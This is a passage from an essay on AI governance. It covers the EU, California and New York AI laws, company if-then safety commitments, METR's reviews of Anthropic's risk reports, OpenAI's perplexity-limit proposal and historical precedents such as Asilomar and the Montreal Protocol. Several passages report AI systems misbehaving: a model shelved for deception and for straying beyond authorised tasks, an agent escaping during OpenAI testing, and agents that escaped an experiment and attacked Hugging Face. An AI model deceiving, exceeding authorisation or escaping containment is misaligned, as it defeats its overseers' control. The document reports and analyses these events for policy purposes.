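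Legislators can also try to write laws that need fewer updates by regulating uses and effects rather than specific techniques. The EU calls this technology neutrality. It makes good enforcement even more important, because a neutral phrase such as "serious risk" leaves the difficult judgment to the official who applies the law.

### The laws of Europe, California and New York

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
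|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **Strictest duties cover** | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | As in California |
| **Main duties** | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on new models | Much as in California |
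| **Reporting incidents** | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **Changing the threshold** | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | The legislature, after yearly advice | The legislature |

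The AI Act also covers uses of AI, and lawmakers changed the timetable for these rules before they applied. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that they start only once technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most systems or August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. Parliament and the member states preferred certainty, and in May 2026 they agreed to drop the readiness trigger and make the two deadlines fixed start dates. A law that legislators can easily update as evidence improves is also easy to change under pressure. Ojanen and colleagues connect the Commission's proposal to growing geopolitical competition and take it as a sign that the Act's claim to be future-proof is already weakening.

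For general-purpose models, the details are in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, companies are expected to define risk levels by what a model can do, say in advance how they will respond at each level, and reassess their frameworks at least once a year. Compute is used to determine which developers are covered, and the protection a model needs then depends on its capabilities. This is sensible because officials can apply a crude test to every developer and save the expensive tests for a few models.

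The American laws leave even more to the companies. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This lets the rule keep up with the technology without new legislation. The company can also weaken the rule whenever it is inconvenient, and the state would mostly have to accept the company's reasons. Congress could also replace both state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law.

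### If-then commitments

The frameworks these laws rely on began as voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to write similar ones. Each contains commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we will have these protections, and until we have them we won't release it". For example, a company might promise that if a model can help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, the company will install filters against such requests and protect the model's weights from theft before releasing it.

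Conditional commitments let people who disagree about the future agree on a plan. Someone who thinks AI will never design pathogens can still promise to take precautions if it does, because they expect never to have to take them. The promise requires no action until the condition is met, so nobody learns how firm it is until then.

Some companies did tighten protections as their models advanced. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for help with weapons. But the protections proved less reliable. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's risk report of that month disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests.

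Other promises became weaker. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the third version of its RSP, in 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized this change and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin said contains nothing binding about the use of models inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility and that the company had accepted other costly restraints, such as strict biological safeguards and the delayed release of Mythos.

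Amodei's defence has some merit. A company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, and a detailed promise from 2023 may fit the models of 2026 badly. But the promise to stop was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when stopping would put the company at a serious disadvantage. If a company can revise its commitment at that point, the commitment is mostly a statement of what the company intends now.

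OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a better sign, because the company gave up a product on the strength of its own tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of internal standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was a matter of weeks. Because the company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, outsiders can't tell how close other models came to failing.

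Some of the restraint in 2026 had little to do with thresholds. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will also have to wait 14 days before using each future frontier model to improve later ones. This wait is close to a true trigger because it begins automatically with each new frontier model. Two weeks is enough to run some tests but probably not to repair a serious fault.

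### What METR found in Anthropic's report

Anthropic first wrote a risk report in 2025 as practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company's estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low".

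METR reviewed that estimate in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version.

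This result is awkward for if-then commitments. If the risk is low because models lack ability, that reassurance will stop holding as they improve, and the company would need a method for detecting when that has happened. METR doubted that the company had such a method.

The review had limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. From 15 October, Anthropic gave four METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and gave up its veto over publishing their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. It kept the right to remove confidential information. When METR reported on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment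 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a fair reason, but readers still have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of what supports it.

The figure for research speed shows why an independent reader matters. In August Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In its private report, Anthropic considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, and METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that the speed-up was 1.97 (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet a rule with a threshold of two would treat them differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the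 evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had also updated that threshold since its previous report. The update may have been right, but a company that both sets a threshold and judges whether it has crossed it can avoid the consequences by moving the threshold or by judging that it hasn't crossed it.

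### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested that all leading laboratories could share one measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text by guessing the next word fragment. The model gives every possible fragment a probability. If it gave the actual next fragment probability p, the loss for that fragment is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss.

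According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants laboratories to agree not to pass a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limit would be based on a model's loss, or prediction error, on computer code kept out of its training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is a perplexity of about 2.7. This means its uncertainty was, on average, equal to a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments of code. Models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), and Pachocki puts the next important range at 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2).

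Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. AI could pass each limit only after a demonstration of sufficient safeguards. They argued that only shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that they had not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair about the proposal so far, which gives no specific limit,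 but too harsh about the principle, since a limit that rises only after a demonstration of safety could still hold a company back for years.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected that loss ignores the second stage of training. In that stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers and for completing tasks. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

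| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model.

Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game. A company could stay under the limit by changing its training so that a model's loss looks worse without making the model weaker. A cap on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

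Companies' scores aren't directly comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Even on identical text, average loss depends on how a model splits the text into fragments. Suppose one model splits a program into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the program equally well, but a rule that stops models with an average loss below 0.9 would stop only the first. Regulators could fix this by requiring a common secret text and measuring loss per character. Neither change would make the measure account for reinforcement learning.

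Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much that neglect matters. Among models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity would then at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' models. Companies under a cap would also have more reason to improve everything other than perplexity.

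Halving the speed could still help a lot if a government needs time to prepare. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that two METR employees welcomed Pachocki's disclosure, and that one thought perplexity was a better measure than compute alone because it also reflects more efficient training. By Kaplan's own summary, Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two men disagree less than the headlines suggested. Kaplan would add tests of a finished model's general ability, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating research, with outside auditors working inside the laboratories. His list is better, but each item is harder to measure than loss, and METR's reviews show how much room for judgment there is.

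### Setting a trigger early enough

A trigger needs a measure that closely tracks the danger, and combining several measures makes it harder for a company to comply with the rule while defeating its purpose. For loss of control, even tests of the finished model are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, so an auditor may have little to verify. Until such methods exist, a government could treat a model with missing or inconclusive test results as if it had crossed the threshold. That would be expensive for companies and give them a reason to pay for better tests.

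Whoever does the measuring must also be able to report an unwelcome result. METR now has access but is not fully free to publish its evidence. Public testing institutes can't order changes, and under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluator and billing the company.

Finally, the protections have to be ready before they are needed, so the threshold must be lower than the level at which models become dangerous. OpenAI's score on Kaplan's index rose from 127 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 149 for o3 in April 2025, or about two points a month. At that rate, if models become dangerous at 160 and a company needs six months to build the protections, the threshold should be 148. If evaluators test only every three months, a model could pass the threshold just after a test, so it should be 142. Faster progress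 would require an even lower threshold, and no threshold would be low enough if the regulator had no protections planned.

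## What happened when earlier technologies were governed before their effects arrived?

Governments and scientists have several times tried to set rules for a technology before most of its effects arrived. None of these attempts came entirely in advance. American bombs had destroyed two cities before diplomats discussed atomic control, and the ozone hole had opened over Antarctica before governments limited the chemicals that caused it. But the people writing the rules still had to guess at most of the possible harm or benefit, which was still to come, as they do with advanced AI.

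### Two attempts to stop a weapon

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Two of its science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan that followed. A group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer decided that inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

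Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, made it tougher. He wanted to abolish the Security Council's veto on atomic matters and to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying all bombs first, within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two powers had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

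Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game. The Soviets had two cards, their secret research and their unknown supplies of uranium, and the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Inspection was just as hard to agree on, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned which Soviet sites to bomb. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe think the plan had so many causes of failure that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control.

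Weaker measures adopted later did better. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with far less power than Baruch had wanted. According to *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, 69 countries with reactor programmes may at some time have been able to pursue nuclear weapons. Ten of them acquired the weapons, and seven others started a programme and abandoned it. The review attributes the limited spread of weapons to a mix of treaties, export controls, American pressure and domestic politics, so the agency deserves only part of the credit.

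A much narrower weapons ban succeeded. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers could see how to build portable ones that would permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem in 1986. In October 1995 governments agreed on a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and it took effect in 1998. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not their development. It also allows range finders and lasers that blind someone by accident. The United States had been working on blinding weapons and a Chinese company was already advertising one, but no army has used them routinely in war.

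Armies gave up very little, because they kept every other use of lasers and had many other ways to disable an enemy. The quality of the institution doesn't explain the result, since *Advanced AI Governance* lists this same convention among international bodies whose design may leave them little capacity to make or carry out policy. The review also says that an effort in the mid-2000s to put "killer robots" on the humanitarian disarmament agenda failed because the idea seemed too speculative.

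### Rules that changed with the evidence

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a common gut bacterium to DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer. They planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after another scientist warned them of the danger. In July 1974 a committee he led asked for a voluntary moratorium on some of these recombinant DNA experiments. Scientists everywhere observed it. Seven months later, at a conference at Asilomar, California, they replaced it with safety rules.

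The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* stated that nobody could estimate the risks well. It set four levels of containment and asked scientists to match the level to the estimated risk. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, while the highest required airlocks, showers and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. It also deferred some experiments, including those with toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The rules were to start strict and change as knowledge improved.

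*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that the US National Institutes of Health then made the rules a condition of its grants, and that companies followed them voluntarily. The feared organisms never appeared, and the rules became looser until, by 2015, they restricted very little.

We can't tell from this outcome whether the precautions would have worked. The special bacteria turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed. Containment that occasionally fails is good enough only for limited harms. In an example from Katja Grace, dangerous organisms escape about once a month and safety rules halve the chance. The rules halve the problem if the organism causes a stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay the end by about a month.

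Asilomar is also a weak precedent for long-term governance. The organisers left out biological weapons and genetic engineering of people, and one of them, David Baltimore, recalled spending little time on dangers more than five years away. The participants also wanted to avoid government regulation, which gave them a reason to settle on rules they could accept. Berg believed that their openness earned public trust, but Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that scientists' habit of governing themselves, for which Asilomar became the model, eventually produced distrust.

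The Montreal Protocol was an international treaty that provided for its own revision. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months later. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of five CFCs by 1999, although researchers had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole.

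The protocol lets its members tighten the limits on a listed chemical by vote, and the new limits bind countries that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members soon used the first procedure, in 1990 to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. A scientific panel reports its findings to members every three or four years, including any new problems.

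The treaty was the first in UN history that every country ratified (Axios, *UN report*, 2023), and AGCanada reports that it has phased out more than 99% of the chemicals it controls. Under current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. In September 2026 the ozone hole reached 10.5 million square miles, its largest size in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and weather, attributed this to the weather and found the long-term recovery still on track.

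Even here, the drafters made mistakes that took decades to find. They exempted CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up in making other products, assuming that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the usual leakage at 3.6%, seven times as much, and found that the use had grown. If this continues, it could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. Another problem was that manufacturers eventually switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments did not agree to cut these until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

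### Rules that made room for something

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was mostly constructive, because it opened space to every country and barred any of them from owning it. Governments signed it ten years after the first satellite and two years before anyone walked on the Moon. It also bans countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. More than 110 states have joined, including every major space power.

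The timing helped because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so each gained from a rule that stopped the winner claiming it. They also gave up little by accepting the weapons ban, since missiles on the ground could already reach any city. The Soviet Union still developed a system that would carry a warhead into space and bring it down before it had completed an orbit, which *Advanced AI Governance* describes as an evasion of the treaty.

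The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to settle who would benefit from lunar mining. It calls the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind", and its members promise to create an international system to govern mining when mining is about to become feasible. People now propose similar triggers for AI. Fewer than 20 states belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Since 2015, American law has let companies own what they extract in space.

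Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the leading countries gave up claims that they might never have been able to make. The 1979 Moon Agreement, by contrast, would have required the countries most likely to mine the Moon to share the proceeds under rules that had not yet been written. This is discouraging for plans to share AI profits, because it is now fairly clear which companies would pay. But those plans can start with a few companies or one parliament, while the Moon Agreement needed the consent of rival states.

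Britain allowed research on human embryos but limited how long scientists could study them. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which recommended in 1984 that licensed scientists be allowed to study human embryos for up to 14 days. At about that point the first trace of the future spine appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. In 1985 members of parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill to stop such research, but the bill ran out of time. The 14-day limit became law in 1990, twelve years after the first IVF birth.

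For 25 years the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped. Scientists have since pressed for more time, and in 2024 the British regulator proposed a limit of 28 days. Scientists can also now build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which lawmakers did not foresee in 1990.

The clear 14-day limit protected embryo research from a ban and gave opponents a rule they could easily check. People who believe that an embryo has the full moral status of a person still regard the law as permission to do wrong, so calling the law a success takes a side on that question.

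### Early rules that may have misfired

In the late 1980s Japanese companies began selling digital audio tape recorders, which could copy music without loss of quality. American record companies feared losing sales, and electronics companies feared lawsuits. Congress settled the matter with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The act required digital recorders to include a system that blocked copies of copies, and it required manufacturers to pay royalties of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank tapes and discs.

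The law covered machines designed mainly to record music, which left out general-purpose computers. People were soon copying music on computers, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not cover a portable MP3 player either. Congress had predicted fairly well that home copying would become a serious problem for record companies, but it made the mistake of tying the rule to one kind of machine.

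Winter and Bullock contrast this law with the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think has held up better. People who blame that approach for weak privacy protection would disagree.

Nuclear power raises the opposite worry, that rules can restrict a technology too much. Winter and Bullock's argument about deaths from overregulation includes the claim that nuclear power saves lives, and that part has good support. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009.

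It is less clear that regulation stopped the nuclear industry from growing. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of the containment building, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Slower growth in electricity demand also led American utilities to cancel orders. Costs fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly.

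Nobody knows how many accidents looser rules would have caused, or how the public would have reacted to them. American regulators probably demanded too much in some cases, which harmed other people's health. But estimating the total number of deaths requires guessing how the whole electricity industry would have developed under different rules.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The successful rules usually covered something narrow, with few producers to watch and an acceptable substitute for whatever people gave up. Some also included a way to revise the rule. The table leaves out nuclear power because people dispute the result.

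| | Narrow object | Few producers | Substitute | Easy revision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | No | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| **Asilomar rules** | Yes | Few funders | Safer bacteria | Yes | Scientists obeyed |
| **Blinding laser ban** | Yes | Yes | Other weapons | No | Has largely held |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Yes | Yes | Other chemicals | Yes | Ozone recovering |
| **Outer Space Treaty** | Fairly | Yes | Ground-based missiles | No | Has largely held |
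| **Moon Agreement** | No | Yes | No | Partly | Few members |
| **14-day limit** | Yes | Yes | Shorter experiments | No | Has held |
| **Audio Home Recording Act** | Yes | Yes | Computers | No | Soon obsolete |

Advanced AI is a much broader target for regulation than a CFC, which is a particular molecule that a chemist can test for. The same AI model may both diagnose diseases and break into computers. Governments could still regulate narrow parts of the problem, for example by forbidding any AI system to launch nuclear weapons or by setting containment levels for laboratory tests. The Asilomar rules are a fairly close model for containment, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from an experiment. The audio law shows that a narrow rule can also target the wrong thing. A rule about what a system can do should last longer than a rule about how engineers build it.

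Few companies can train frontier models, and even fewer can make the chips. The market for CFCs was similar, with one American company, DuPont, making about a quarter of them. But cheaper training lets more developers reach any given level of ability, whereas making CFCs did not get easier each year in the same way. Having few producers also makes a rule easier to enforce once governments have agreed to it, but does much less to make them agree. The Baruch Plan failed even though only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1946, and the United States didn't want to give up its advantage.

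The comparison is probably least favourable on substitutes. Refrigerator makers could change chemicals and still sell refrigerators. A laboratory that stopped short of superintelligence could sell safer AI tools, which might satisfy most customers but not an army that feared a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons lose much of their strategic value once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage, and if they are right, a government would find it much harder to settle for less. A substitute can also defeat a rule, as the computer did in 1992, or cause new damage, as hydrofluorocarbons did.

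Revision is the easiest of these conditions to copy, and several AI laws already provide for it. But reviews would have to come much faster than the ozone panel's, which can take four years because the ozone layer changes over decades. Revision also works only if people can recover from early mistakes. The members of the Montreal Protocol had time to correct a 50% cut that was too small, but the parties to an agreement on superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

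Less encouragingly for AI, most of the successful rules required people to give up things they did not badly want or could not yet do. Armies did not need to blind soldiers, and in 1990 no biologist could grow an embryo for 14 days. This favours setting some limits on AI now, before anyone has built a profitable business or a military plan that depends on crossing them. It also suggests that these successes are weak evidence about whether governments would give up something they value highly, as a treaty against superintelligence would require. CFCs are the best counterexample, since they were profitable and useful, but replacing them cost much less than giving up the most capable AI might.

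### How much can eight cases prove?

The table's eight cases are too few to work out which of the four conditions mattered most, because conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations. The sample is also biased. People remember Asilomar and Montreal partly for how they turned out, while many proposals that governments ignored never became well known enough to study.

Larger collections of cases give conflicting evidence about acting early. *Advanced AI Governance* cites a review of nearly 100 environmental disputes in which false alarms were rare and the fear of them often delayed action. It also lists technologies that lawyers and legislators may have worried about too early, including weather modification, deep-sea mining and self-driving cars. Environmental disputes often concern a substance already in use, so the review may be a better guide to limited harms from today's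 AI than to systems nobody has built.

People draw different lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues that it shows how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty, and proposes designing agreements that make giving it up politically easier. Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted controls may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Both readings fit the facts, because the plan failed only once and for several reasons.

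Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to pay less attention to the outcome and more to how officials formed their beliefs. This gives better evidence because one episode contains many separate decisions. After the war, many American officials were sure that their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and skill to come close to repeating it. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended in 1949. Bush and Conant had given the government a much closer forecast, four years, in 1944. A government that puts off an AI agreement because it expects to stay ahead is relying on the same kind of estimate that Groves made.

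## Can institutions keep serving the long run?

Bush and Conant gave the American government a good forecast in 1944, but many officials were still unprepared for the Soviet bomb five years later. Knowing more about the future helps little if the people in charge have no reason to act on it. A health minister who stocks protective equipment for a pandemic spends the money this year, but if the pandemic comes in 15 years, a successor gets the credit. A company that delays a product to make it safer loses sales immediately, while much of the benefit may go to people who aren't its customers.

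One remedy is to give some decisions to people whom voters or shareholders can't easily remove, as many countries do with judges. A secure post lets a judge make fair but unpopular rulings, but it also protects a judge who rules badly. Protecting a long-term mandate therefore usually makes the people who hold it less accountable.

### Four proposals for governments

*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by the philosophers John and MacAskill, traces political short-termism to three sources. Politicians know too little about the future effects of their policies. They care more about themselves and people they know than about people who don't exist yet. Their institutions reward quick results, since elections come every few years and official estimates of what a law will cost rarely cover more than a decade. Distrust makes this worse, because voters have good reason not to fund a long-term project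 if they expect a later government to divert the money.

Tyler John and William MacAskill's most modest proposal is a research institute inside government that chooses its own topics and reports on long-term trends. The US Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. It produced 750 studies, and a 1990 survey found that 91% of congressional staff considered its reports useful or very useful. One analysis concluded that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion.

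They also propose a permanent "futures assembly" of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary. No country has tried this, but Ireland's citizens' assembly, set up in 2016, prompted the referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion. This shows that an assembly can influence a parliament, but it is weaker evidence that citizens chosen by lot would speak for people in 2200, because the Irish members were discussing a law that affected people they knew.

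A posterity impact statement would require legislators to publish the long-term effects of a bill, as builders in many countries must do for environmental effects. In a stricter version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. John and MacAskill want the statements to give future people the same weight as present ones. Harm to 1,000 people in 100 years would then count as harm to 1,000 people today, whereas discounting future people at 2% a year would count it as harm to only 138. Officials could still give less weight to effects they were unsure about.

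The most radical proposal is an upper house of parliament that would represent only future generations and have to approve every law. John and MacAskill would choose its members by lot, some of them from a pool of experts. Members' pensions would be set decades later, based on the results of their decisions. This seems a weak incentive, since one member in a house of 200 could do little to change those results, and a pension can only reward results that appear while the member is alive. John and MacAskill suggest that each later house could set an earlier one's pensions, which would make every house consider how its successors will judge it. They call the idea speculative and expect it to take decades or centuries, but they think governments could adopt the other three reforms now.

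### Roles for an AI institution

In *Foundations for the Future* (2021), the AI policy researcher Charlotte Stix describes four roles that a new AI institution could take. Suppose European inspectors are taking too long to assess high-risk AI systems. An analyser would find and report the delay. A developer would propose which new bodies should do the work and how. A coordinator would help countries share what they had learned, and an investigator would check whether companies and inspectors were obeying the law.

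Each role needs a different kind of protection. An analyser can go wrong if the people who commission its reports also choose the questions and supply the data. Stix suggests giving the developer a mandate that outlasts election cycles and doesn't depend on the current political agenda. She considered a European AI agency likely within ten years. The European Commission opened an AI Office in 2024, but the office is part of the Commission, so it lacks the independence she wanted for a developer.

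Stix also warns that an institution's first members can set its direction for years. Independence would therefore protect early mistakes as well as the mandate, which matters a great deal for AI because experts have predicted it badly.

### Finland, Wales, Israel and Hungary

Several parliaments have already created bodies to speak for the future:

| | Began | Strongest power | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
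| **Finland's Committee for the Future** | 1993 | Prepares parliament's reply to the government's report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |
| **Israel's Commission for Future Generations** | 2001 | Could ask for time to study a bill | No commissioner after 2006, law repealed in 2010 |
| **Hungary's ombudsman for future generations** | 2008 | Could investigate complaints and take part in court cases | Became a deputy ombudsman in 2012 |
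| **Wales's Future Generations Commissioner** | 2016 | Public bodies must follow recommendations or give reasons for refusing | Survives |

The Finnish committee's 17 members are ordinary members of parliament from both government and opposition parties. The parties fill its seats, so they have little reason to see it as a rival. It rarely handles bills, which also helps it survive but makes it hard to name a law that would have been different without it.

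Israel's only Commissioner for Future Generations, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and ask a parliamentary committee to wait for his opinion. He could not veto bills, but a delay near the end of a session can stop one from passing. Members of parliament objected to the cost and to an unelected official interfering in their work, and they did not replace him when his term ended.

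Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, Sándor Fülöp, dealt mostly with environmental complaints. After the Fidesz party and its allies won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, they wrote a new constitution that put the separate ombudsmen under a single commissioner. The ombudsman for future generations became a deputy with less freedom to act alone. The same change demoted the ombudsman for minorities, so hostility to long-term policy may not have been the cause.

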